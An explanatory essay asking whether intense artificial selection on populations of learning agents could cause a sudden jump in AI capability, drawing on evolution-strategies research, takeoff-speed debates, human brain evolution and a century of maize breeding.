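# Could intense artificial selection on learning systems produce a sudden jump in capability?

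## What strong selection is and what would count as a jump

In artificial selection, a person decides which members of a population reproduce, either by eye or with a score. Farmers did this with crops and animals long before anyone understood heredity, and engineers have done it with candidate designs since the 1960s. One claim about the future of AI is that strong, rapid selection on populations of learning systems could quickly combine separate abilities into one general system.

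Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 learning agents, programs that act on tasks and improve with practice. One is unusually good at writing code, another at negotiating prices, another at planning delivery routes. Every evening the laboratory scores them all, deletes all but the best fifty, and makes a hundred copies of each survivor with small random changes. A month of this produces thirty generations. According to the claim, one of those generations may include an agent that can code, negotiate and plan, and can also handle work that nobody scored. There might be very little sign of it in earlier agents.

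### The loop

The evening routine works because the agents differ, the copies resemble the agents they came from, and the differences affect how many copies an agent leaves. Biologists call these conditions variation, inheritance and selection. If any one is missing, the population stops improving by this route. For example, identical agents give the laboratory nothing to choose between, and copies that don't resemble their parents lose whatever got the parents selected. The score that decides which agents leave copies is called the fitness function. Selection intensity measures how hard the laboratory selects, as the difference between the chosen parents' average score and the whole population's, in standard deviations.

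Software has to be designed carefully to meet all three conditions. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes language models that copy themselves and pass random changes on to the copies, which supplies inheritance and variation. The first of these models copied itself so well that selection had almost nothing to improve, so the researchers deliberately built a poor copier and let it evolve in a population. They also needed places in the program where a random change would alter the copier slightly instead of breaking it, and ordinary Python code has few such places.

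A looser version of the loop may already run across the whole AI industry. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism. Reproduction then means fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs) or building the next generation, and models that succeed in use leave more descendants. The market for models lies somewhere between a breeder setting and an ecosystem setting. In a breeder setting, such as the laboratory, people set the fitness function and control the copying. In an ecosystem setting, nobody is in control, and whatever persists and spreads gets copied.

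### Selection between systems and training within one

Most AI systems get their abilities from gradient descent. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the network's error, then changes every weight slightly in its direction. This modifies a single network, without copying or discarding any.

Selection needs much less information than gradient training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains that gradient training computes exact derivatives through the network, whereas a method that scores variants only has to run each one and record the result. The researchers wanted to reward a model for agreement between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knew the answer. Standard gradient training handles the two as unrelated inputs, but a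 single score can depend on both. In the same way, a fitness function can reward an agent for being good at both coding and negotiation, without anyone knowing which weights would have to change.

The two processes can run side by side, with agents learning by day and the laboratory selecting by night. There is also a family of methods that sits awkwardly between them, called evolution strategies, which *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) extended to language models with billions of weights. The method makes a few dozen variants of one model by adding random noise to its weights and scores each variant. It then moves the original model by a weighted average of the noise:

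Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the model's weights; N is the number of variants; εᵢ is the noise in variant i; Zᵢ is that variant's score relative to the others, measured in standard deviations; and α is the step size. The method discards all N variants at the end of the round.

An experiment shows that evolution strategies work differently from copying the best variants. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles with thirty variants per round. For most of the run, all thirty scored worse than the model they came from, so replacing it with the best variant would have made it worse. The model kept improving anyway, because some variants were less bad than others and the differences pointed in a useful direction. In a simplified mathematical model of the process, the useful part of each step has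 an expected length of α however many variants there are, while the random part shrinks as α√((d−1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of variants. When the researchers followed only the best of the thirty, scaled down to a normal step, the model improved more slowly. A success for evolution strategies is therefore evidence about a way of training one model, but little evidence about what happens when people copy winners.

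*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) suggests that gradient descent in a network with far more weights than it needs is itself a process of variation and selection among parts of the network. That may well be accurate, but the claim about jumps depends on copying whole systems, which gradient descent does not do.

### Four claims in one

The story of the 5,000 agents sounds like a single prediction, but it contains four:

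1. Stronger selection speeds progress.
2. Separate abilities combine in one system.
3. The result is general, meaning that one system does well on many kinds of task, including kinds on which nobody selected it.
4. All this happens faster than the earlier trend.

Selection alone can be much slower than selection combined with learning. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose environment suddenly changes, raising the best frequency for some action from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 already takes the action at the new best frequency. With selection alone, the population needs about 145 generations to recover 99 percent of the growth it lost. If individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap per generation and passing the gain on, it needs 22. If each also tries one random improvement per generation before learning, it needs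 about 6.

Selection in this model can only spread behaviour that some individual already has, because the model leaves out mutation. Testing more variants helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from one variant per generation to ten cuts the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. In the most favourable case, where a single try could close almost the whole gap, the contribution of n variants to the rate of adaptation grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which increases very slowly. On harder problems, this contribution has an upper limit. The model has only one behaviour, with one best value, so it cannot show whether different abilities would ever come together.

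Strong selection could prevent two abilities from being combined in one agent. Suppose a population includes a skilled coder and a skilled negotiator, fifty agents survive each evening, and the fitness function gives most of its weight to code. The best coder survives the first evening and leaves a hundred copies. If those copies outscore everyone else the next day, they take all fifty places on the second evening, and the negotiator's line ends. Scores have risen very quickly, but the population has fewer abilities left to combine. Combining two abilities in one agent requires either recombination, which makes a new member from parts of two or more existing ones, or a single line that gains one ability after another without losing the earlier ones.

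Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, ran an experiment close to the opening picture. They took language models that had finished their general training, made up to 5,000 copies with random noise added to the weights, scored them all on a task and kept the best fifty. With large models, a substantial share of the copies beat the original on some task. When the researchers compared 500 copies on seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to chemistry, they found specialists rather than better all-round models. The copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others.

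Gan and Isola combined the fifty winners by having them vote on each answer. For the same amount of training compute, the vote mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, but it takes fifty times as much compute to run, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. An initial trial showed that distillation could reduce the compute needed to run it. All fifty had won on the same task, so the vote did not combine different skills, such as chemistry and coding. There was also only one round of selection, so the winners were not copied and varied again. The experiment gives good evidence that picking from many variants can find improvements quickly, but hardly any that abilities merge.

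Even if they did merge, an agent that codes, negotiates and plans might fail at a fourth task. It may also have lost older skills while gaining those three. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports such losses in language models tuned with evolution strategies. And if a general agent did appear, it might still arrive at the ordinary pace. If nightly selection took six years to produce one and ordinary training would have taken five, the first three claims would be true but there would be no jump.

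### A jump to general AI, or a jump from it

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) distinguishes two events that arguments about sudden progress in AI often conflate. "Sudden emergence" is a leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly what a person can. "Explosive aftermath" is a leap that may follow, from AGI to something far more capable, perhaps because the first such system speeds up AI research. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry on the term, adds that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean. The claim about selection concerns sudden emergence. Either event could happen without the other. For example, selection might produce an AGI within a month that never improves itself further.

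In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a sudden jump as the "brain in a box" scenario, a term he borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems stay narrow and matter little for years, and then one system with roughly human abilities appears within a day or a month. He thought other paths deserved at least as much attention. AI systems might take over a few more tasks each year while individual systems slowly became broader. Or, as his colleague Eric Drexler had argued, specialised systems might keep doing most tasks, since it is often easier to build two good specialists than one system that does both jobs well. This second possibility counts against the selection claim, because a fitness function that rewards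 performance on particular tasks will favour specialists wherever they perform better.

The brain in a box scenario, taken literally, starts from a world without general-purpose AI, but general-purpose language models have been in wide use for years. A sudden increase in the breadth of AI capabilities is still possible. It would matter because, as Garfinkel argued, gradual change lets people see small failures before large ones and prepare institutions in time. He also said that a careful mapping from the evolution of human intelligence onto AI development could raise his estimate of a sudden jump more than any other argument. The selection claim could supply that mapping if the parallel holds.

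### Measuring a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a sudden jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. For example, if the best score on a hypothetical test had been rising 5 points a year and one system then gained 20 points in a month, that month would have brought four years of progress. At the old rate, the score would have risen about 0.4 points in that month.

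For comparison, AI Impacts found a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. Much larger jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten technological events that clearly produced more than a century of such progress at once on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain.

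The size of a jump depends on how one draws the old trend, and AI Impacts admits to using judgment there. If the invented score had been doubling every year, from 5 to 10 to 20, then another 20 points would be one year's progress instead of four. Gaining them in a month would still be fast. AI Impacts sets aside measures that start from zero, because the first gain would count as infinitely many years of progress. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the world's stock of that scooter from zero to one.

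Self-reinforcing growth is harder to classify. If each generation improves slightly faster than the one before, no single step breaks the trend, and AI Impacts does not strictly count this as a discontinuity. But it could look like one from outside if generations are short. With a new generation every night, progress that is smooth from day to day can look like a sudden jump on a chart with one point per year. Laboratories and governments respond in weeks and months, so calendar time is the right scale for judging the claim.

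A jump on one test can also mean almost no gain in general ability. Suppose the invented test is one of ten, each rising 5 points a year. If an agent gains 20 points on it and stays level on the other nine, its average rises by 2 points, about five months of progress. If it also loses 10 points on each of two other tests, as a specialist might, its average does not change. The risk of being misled is greatest when the test was the fitness function, because selection favors whatever raises that score. Lo and Zhao added a faulty target to their model and found that the agents converged on it just as fast as they had on the right one, and that they reached it sooner when there were more variants. A held-out test, whose results never influence which members leave copies, guards against part of this problem.

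Tests of breadth often have no earlier results for comparison. Some people saw AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, as a jump in the ability of one system to play several games. AI Impacts asked whether anyone had tried to improve on that measure before. If nobody had, there is no earlier rate of progress to use in calculating how many years of progress an impressive result represents.

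## The human lineage as a precedent

Natural selection has produced general intelligence at least once. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about seven million years ago, and only one of the two lineages went on to build power stations. People who expect AGI to emerge suddenly often argue from this case, roughly as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the two lineages separated recently by evolutionary standards.
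2. Humans can do a vast range of things that chimpanzees can't, including things their ancestors never needed to do, such as designing a nuclear reactor.
3. So a fairly small set of biological changes was enough to produce general intelligence.
4. Natural selection found those changes without aiming at them.
5. So selection on AI systems could find something similar, and their abilities could rise very suddenly when it does.

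The first two premises are fairly safe. According to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about AI risk, the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. The page compares this with a pile of uranium, where a little extra can make an enormous difference. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows by itself if each sets off slightly more than one. Nobody knows which change in human brains mattered most, though, so nobody can say how far AI is from a similar threshold.

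Most disagreement is about the third and fifth steps. Small biological changes might not have been enough on their own, and a leap that looks sudden in the fossil record could have taken many thousands of generations.

### Returns on selection

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used human evolution to estimate how much intelligence each additional unit of selection adds. If these gains had been shrinking steeply, each advance should have taken much longer than the one before. By his dates, 3.2 million years separated *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million separated *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*.

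He admits that those species are arbitrary markers, so he adds a second argument. If returns fell steeply, other species should have had time to catch up. Chimpanzees, for example, could have reached simple strings of words while human ancestors were slowly progressing from those to full grammar. But only one species has anything like human language, whereas millions are poisonous and none of those is far ahead of the rest.

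One objection is that selection on brains may have become far stronger in the human line, and a thousandfold increase could hide a steep fall in returns. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably shifted toward brains, because competition between humans depends on brains much more than competition between scorpions does. But he thinks population genetics limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations if it does, where N is the population size.

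In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1 percent reproductive advantage has a 2 percent chance of spreading and needs about 2,300 generations to do so, or 58,000 years at 25 years per generation. With a 0.1 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 percent and the time rises to more than half a million years. Mutations with tiny benefits hardly ever spread, so the ones that built the human brain must each have given a fairly large advantage. Yudkowsky allows one exception, which is that if everyone competes for the cleverest mates, a very small mental advantage can bring a large reproductive advantage.

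Some improvements also have to come in order. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, then A has to become common before selection can do much for B. Stronger selection makes each mutation spread faster, but A still has to spread first. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains after a few hundred thousand generations.

The human lineage is evidence against falling returns to selection, but it doesn't require rising returns. Yudkowsky says that the apparent acceleration in human evolution could come entirely from selection on intelligence getting stronger, with each unit of selection achieving about as much as before. That would support the claim that stronger selection speeds progress, but it would also explain the acceleration without a threshold.

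In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky argued that there must be small changes in design that bring in many kinds of ability at once. He reasoned that selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains later coped with metallurgy and nuclear physics, and natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. He added that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10 percent of the human impact on the world.

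Comparing humans with living chimpanzees exaggerates how suddenly human abilities appeared, because chimpanzees are not human ancestors and the intermediate species, including *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Two surviving species can differ greatly even if no generation differed much from its parents.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans far outstripped chimpanzees but disputes that this implies a similar jump for AI. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that later made humans so powerful, such as making technology and accumulating culture. Simple changes might make chimpanzees much better at these things, but selection did not favor those changes because they would have done little to help an individual chimpanzee reproduce.

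If a farmer breeds hens for egg production for a century and then starts breeding them for weight, their average weight will stay flat for a hundred years and then suddenly climb. Someone who saw only the weights might conclude that the hens had crossed a biological threshold, when the farmer had started selecting for a different trait. Christiano thinks that human usefulness (the ability to do science, build things and so on) leapt in this way while reproductive fitness rose smoothly. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so he expects the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly too.

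*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Evolution moves in small steps, so if it produced a large rise in intelligence, some slight change in design must make a large difference to ability. A search that always takes the step that most improves ability should find such a change sooner than one that wanders, so direct selection for intelligence might make a jump more likely. The essay also argues that developers probably don't select for intelligence directly, since in practice they use narrow substitutes such as test scores.

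A commenter on that essay defended Christiano, arguing that evolution may have gone hundreds of millions of years without selecting for general intelligence, then begun to favour it and made fast but continuous progress. If so, the human leap is not evidence of a discontinuity.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, split Christiano's reply into two questions: whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. He gave a yes to the first a probability of 50 percent and a yes to the second 30 percent, but warned that both numbers were very rough. If Christiano's reply requires a yes to both, and the two are independent, it has a 15 percent chance of holding. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting very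 fast progress, because many other considerations bear on the question.

His doubts about the first question come from asking why other animals have so little culture. He gave 45 percent to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection rarely favours cultural skills directly. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about lies. But he gave 40 percent to the possibility that advanced cultural skills aren't much use until an animal is already clever and sociable, and 15 percent to the possibility that they are too complex for such animals to evolve. Either would mean that one ability can increase suddenly once others are in place, even if someone has been selecting for it throughout.

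On the second question, Ngo's main example is that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Sudden jumps are rare in technology, but Ngo thinks AI could be an exception because training does most of the detailed design and people don't understand the results well. If an overlooked idea makes computing power more productive, finding it late produces a bigger jump because there is much more computing power to use. Developers may also select for whatever is easy to measure and hope that it generalises, which would make their position more like evolution's than Christiano allows.

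Ngo's examples show that developers can overlook things for years, which is enough to make smooth progress uncertain. However, the more robust part of Christiano's reply is that developers select for usefulness, and even a mediocre search for usefulness can still make steady progress. The reply is weakest where the fitness function is a proxy for something nobody can measure well, such as general ability.

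### Did brains grow gradually or in steps?

If selection for intelligence began late and then worked steadily, brain size should have risen fairly smoothly from that point. Skulls give some evidence on this, though only about size.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. Brain volume changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed roughly level until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* also describes something like a step, with a steep upturn when the genus *Homo* appears around 2.5 million years ago.

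Other recent work supports gradual growth. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls from humans and their extinct relatives, allowing for body mass. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to reflect uncertainty about dates and family relationships. Brains grew relative to bodies within species, faster in later species, with no sign of extra growth where new species split off. They say this contradicts the view that brain size rose in brief bursts between long periods of no change.

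*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that a model with steady direction and acceleration fitted best, though only slightly better than one with acceleration alone. Some researchers doubt the gradual account. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* attributes that account partly to an old assumption that only one human species could exist at a time.

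Much of this conflict may come from the scale at which people look. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, point out that a weak, persistent push combined with large fluctuations looks like a trend from a distance and like separate episodes close up. They find it unusual that the push lasted so long. In a survey of 251 series of fossil measurements from many lineages, steady change in one direction best described only 5 percent of the series, or 13 percent with more sensitive methods.

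Even the stepwise reading gives little support for the kind of jump that would matter for AI. Gingerich's first period of growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. A laboratory running one generation per night would need about 55 years to complete that many.

On the other hand, natural selection may have been far slower than it had to be. Brain volume in Gingerich's series rose by about 13 standard deviations over roughly 128,000 generations. He estimated that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, in either direction, which is about the same as biologists find in living populations. If every one of those changes had been toward larger brains, the full rise would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years. This is only arithmetic, and a real population might run out of useful variation long before the end. But it suggests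 that a breeder selecting for brain size could have enlarged brains much faster than natural selection did.

The history of stone toolmaking looks more like a series of separate advances than one leap in general ability, though stone tools are a very incomplete record of what people could do. Ben‐Dor and Barkai report that toolmakers got steadily more cutting edge from each kilogram of stone until the Middle Palaeolithic, when the gains levelled off. The number of steps needed to make a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago and then rose.

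### Culture and the loss of learned knowledge

Brain volume has fallen slightly since the end of the last ice age, while human abilities have grown enormously, so bigger brains can't explain the growth. The most likely explanation is culture, meaning the knowledge and skills people learn from one another and pass on.

Some critics of the comparison with AI think culture explains the human leap almost entirely. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and its offspring inherit genes, which change very slowly. Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments per second. Over a generation of twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, compared with a single round of genetic selection. If people pass on one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. This figure is very rough because it counts one adjustment in a brain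 as equal to one round of selection, but the true ratio could be much lower and still be large.

On this account, brains improved smoothly, and the leap came when humans found a way to preserve knowledge that would otherwise have been lost at death. AI training has no such loss to fix. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, and a new language model learns from centuries of human writing during its first training run, so it doesn't have to build up a culture from nothing. AI could still improve very quickly, for instance by doing AI research or producing better training data, but the human case would be no reason to expect it.

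Passing on knowledge doesn't seem enough to explain the jump in human capability, because other animals do it too. Young lions, for example, learn to hunt partly by watching adults. The usual answer is that each generation of lions passes on about as much as it received, whereas human knowledge grows. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why human knowledge began to grow.

One possibility is more accurate copying. Ngo notes that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the expected length of a chain of learners. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected length is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. A smooth improvement in copying can therefore steeply increase the value of culture, so the cultural explanation may have a threshold of its own. AI systems are already past that threshold, since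 files can be copied almost perfectly.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that poor long-term memory and a limited ability to keep learning may be holding AI systems back, and that fixing these might make everything else "click". This would resemble the human case, because systems that now lose much of what they work out would start to keep it. Whether the change was sudden would depend on how well earlier, partial fixes had worked, since a system that keeps a tenth of what it learns would already show some of the benefit.

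### Who writes the learning algorithm?

Human evolution could also be a poor guide because people may not build AGI by anything like selection. Steven Byrnes makes this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Evolution produced the brain's way of learning, and each brain then learned about the world. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model. In that comparison, programmers design the way of learning, which in humans came from evolution.

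He gives two main reasons to expect this to continue. The first is that engineers who copied animals, such as the builders of early aircraft, studied how wings work rather than breeding flying machines. The second is that learning algorithms suit human design better than automated search. They rest on a few simple principles, and each one can take weeks to run, so testing millions of candidates takes an enormous amount of computing. Automated search is a good way to produce a program that recognises trucks, by contrast, because such a program runs in a fraction of a second and involves far too much detail for anyone to write by hand.

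One objection is that researchers already build systems that learn how to learn. Byrnes replies that in the work he knew of, these systems adjusted settings within an algorithm that people had designed. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is a harder case for him. He concedes that it learns something, in a sense, as text passes through its layers, and that training produced this ability without anyone designing it. But he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. His argument depends much more on that doubt now that general-purpose language models are widely used.

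Another objection is that evolution shouldn't have needed billions of years to reach a technological civilisation if a simple learning algorithm is enough. Byrnes answers that such an algorithm also needs the right goals, size and surroundings. For example, early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas if nobody listened, or by listening if nobody had ideas to share.

If Byrnes is right, selection is unlikely to invent the basic learning method of an AGI, but it could still do a good deal. He thinks automated search over settings may well be part of building AGI, and the laboratory with 5,000 agents starts with agents that already know how to learn. But the more of the design people supply, the less we can infer from human evolution about what selection would add.

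### The computation needed to rerun evolution

A laboratory could in principle ignore all this and simulate what evolution did. The computation required depends mainly on how much of evolution it simulates. Yudkowsky estimates that a human brain has 10¹⁴ connections, each active up to 100 times per second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second. The table combines that figure and a lower one with illustrative population sizes.

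| What the laboratory reruns | Brains active at once | Operations per second in each | Years | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lineage, low estimate | 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 2 million | 6 × 10³¹ |
| Human lineage, high estimate | 100,000 | 10¹⁶ | 2 million | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| All animals with nervous systems | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | 500 million | 5 × 10⁴³ |

The last row assumes that the average animal has only 300 neurons, about as many as a small worm. Its total is still almost a billion times the high estimate for the human lineage, because there are so many small animals and the period is so long. Yudkowsky's crude figure for the whole human species is 10²⁶ operations per second. At that rate, reaching the high estimate for the human lineage would take about twenty years.

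The totals could be too low, because they leave out the animals' bodies and environment and assume that a rerun of evolution would succeed. Evolution produced a technological species on Earth, but only members of such a species can ask how it happened, so this one success is weak evidence about how often other attempts would fail. The totals could also be far too high, because natural selection acts mostly on traits other than intelligence, such as immunity, and a mutation with a 1 percent advantage takes thousands of generations to spread. In the nightly laboratory, by contrast, copies of one outstanding agent can take over by the second evening.

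The low estimates also assume the most advanced starting point, because rerunning only the last two million years of evolution means beginning with an ape that already walks, sees, remembers and lives in groups.

### Selecting for general ability on purpose

Deliberate selection would probably raise a measured ability much faster than natural selection raised brain size, but making the result general would be harder. Human ancestors were not selected for reactor design or algebra, yet their descendants can do both. This gives some reason to hope that selection on a limited set of tasks will produce wider ability. However, many other animals also faced selection for tool use or social skill, and only the human lineage developed such broad abilities.

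The fitness function may also have to keep getting harder. Ben‐Dor and Barkai argue that a problem of fixed size can't explain two million years of change in one direction. They look for problems that grow because of how a species responds to them. For example, a growing body of culture gives each generation more to learn, which favours better learners, who then add to the culture. A fixed set of tests doesn't get harder as agents improve, so once they do well on all of the tests, there is little difference in their scores for selection to act on.

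Human history also suggests that separate abilities can be combined with very little selection. A metalworker and a chemist can teach each other, or teach the same apprentice. The laboratory could similarly train one agent on the outputs of its best coding, negotiating and planning agents. If an agent that could do all three appeared soon afterwards, much of its combined ability would be due to this teaching rather than selection.

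Finally, the chance of a sudden leap depends on what the laboratory copies each night. If it copies whole trained networks, each new agent starts with everything its parent learned, so the loss of knowledge that held back other animals never occurs. If it keeps only the designs of the best learners and trains every new agent from scratch, progress could be slow for a long time, until some agents found a way to leave useful notes for the next generation. A sudden leap like the human one would be much more plausible in that case, but this would be a very wasteful way to develop AI because the agents would have to repeat the same learning every night.

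## Maize breeding and citrate-eating bacteria

The arithmetic on brain size left open whether a breeder would have run out of useful variation. Nobody can test this on human ancestors, but maize breeders in Illinois have been running a similar experiment since 1896, selecting one variety every year for a single measured trait. Their results came gradually. In a later experiment, bacteria showed no improvement at eating citrate for about fifteen years, then a large one within months. The two experiments give a fairly good idea of when strong selection leads to steady progress and when to something more like a jump.

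### A century of selection in Illinois

C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began with a maize variety called Burr's White. *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds without Losing Hard Endosperm* describes how the ears with the most protein became the parents of one line and the ears with the least became the parents of another. Breeders selected a second pair of lines for high and low oil in the same way. They repeated the selection after each harvest, adding one generation a year, and never brought in plants from outside.

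*The Effects of Selection* (1915), which covers the first seventeen years, reports 10.9 percent protein in the original maize, 14.83 percent in the high line and 7.71 percent in the low line. After 100 generations, protein had risen to 32 percent in the high line and fallen to 4 percent in the low line, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection for a Native Gene with the Same Promoter*. Oil content started at 4 to 6 percent, then rose to 20 percent in one line and fell to 1 percent in the other.

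The high-protein line therefore gained about 0.23 percentage points a year over the first 17 years and about 0.21 over the next 83. Averages over long periods could hide short bursts, but *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection for flowering time in maize* describes the Illinois response as steady. Protein content tripled, reaching a level far outside the original range, without any visible jump.

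The low lines did slow down. The low-protein line lost about 0.19 points a year at first but only 0.04 a year afterwards. The low lines probably slowed mainly because they were near a lower limit, not because they lacked variation. Oil content can't fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line had reached the minimum a seed needs to stay alive. After almost fifty generations, breeders reversed the direction of selection in some plants from each line. The plants from the low lines responded rapidly, as *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes, so they must still have carried plenty of gene versions that raise oil and protein.

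The response was so smooth because no single genetic change was big enough to cause a visible jump. Researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70 and traced which stretches of DNA went with high oil in the descendants. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions contributed and that none accounted for more than 2 percent of the difference.

Small effects can still add up to something no earlier plant had. Suppose oil content depends on 50 regions, and each plant has an even chance of getting the better version at each one. The average plant has 25 of the better versions. A plant with all 50 would turn up about once in 10¹⁵ plants, too rarely to be found in the original field. But maize plants mix their genes when they reproduce, so selection can raise the average from 25 to 30, then to 35, until plants with nearly all 50 are common.

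Recombination worked very well here, but all of the gene variants it combined affected one trait, protein content. The large gain in protein also didn't bring a comparable gain in the maize's value as feed, because most of the extra protein in the high line is prolamins. These contain hardly any lysine, the nutrient that farmers have to add to maize feed by mixing in soybeans.

### The breeder's equation

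The breeder's equation predicts how far one generation of selection will move a population's average:

R = h²S

R, the response, is the difference between the offspring's average and the average of the whole population their parents came from. S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above that population average. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. If an ear is rich in protein only because its plant grew in good soil, its offspring won't inherit the extra protein.

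Dividing S by the population's standard deviation, σ, gives the selection intensity, i. So S = iσ, and the response is h²iσ.

Suppose a trait has a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.3. If a breeder keeps the best 20 percent of plants, the selection intensity is 1.40, so the parents average 14 points above the population mean. Their offspring keep 30 percent of that advantage, or 4.2 points. The table shows the results of stricter selection, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

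| Share of plants kept | Selection intensity | Gain in one generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 4.2 points |
| 1% | 2.67 | 8.0 points |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.1 points |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 11.9 points |

Selecting the best 1 percent of plants instead of the best 20 percent is twenty times stricter but less than doubles the gain, because plants become scarce very quickly toward the end of a bell curve. A plant needs to be 0.84 standard deviations above average to make the top 20 percent, and 2.33 to make the top 1 percent. Most plants that pass the higher bar pass it only narrowly, because almost none are four or five standard deviations above average. Each further tenfold cut in the fraction selected adds roughly two points to the gain.

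The imagined laboratory that keeps fifty agents out of 5,000 is already selecting the top 1 percent. Keeping fifty out of 500,000 would take a hundred times the resources and raise the gain per generation by about half. Heritability matters just as much as intensity. If it fell from 0.3 to 0.15, keeping the top 1 percent would gain only 4.0 points, slightly less than keeping the top 20 percent gained at a heritability of 0.3. Noisy test scores can lower heritability in this way when the agents are software.

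### How strict selection uses up variation

The equation covers one generation. Over many generations, strict selection has a second drawback, because fewer parents carry fewer versions of each gene. By a standard approximation, a population bred from N parents loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variance per generation through chance alone.

In a field of 1,000 plants with the same trait as before, a mild programme that keeps 20 percent has 200 parents, and the population loses 0.25 percent of its genetic variance per generation. A strict programme that keeps 1 percent has ten parents, and the population loses 5 percent. If nothing replaces the lost variance, the strict programme gains less per generation than the mild one from the 16th generation onward, and its total gain falls behind by the 36th. These figures leave out the variation that selection itself removes by making the best gene versions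 universal, which also happens faster in the strict programme.

Chance also affected the Illinois lines. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* cites a comparison of the high-oil and low-oil lines after 68 generations, in which random drift could largely account for the differences at six marker genes. The lines still kept responding to selection, partly because each of the 50 or more regions has such a small effect that selection acts on it only weakly, so unfavourable versions take a long time to disappear.

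New mutations can also replace the genetic variation that selection removes. *Dearth of polymorphism* describes an experiment in which breeders selected flour beetles for weight over 130 generations. The beetles got steadily heavier while their genetic variance fell only slightly, and new mutations were the best explanation. It also cites an experiment in which canola plants with almost no genetic differences at the start still responded to five generations of selection.

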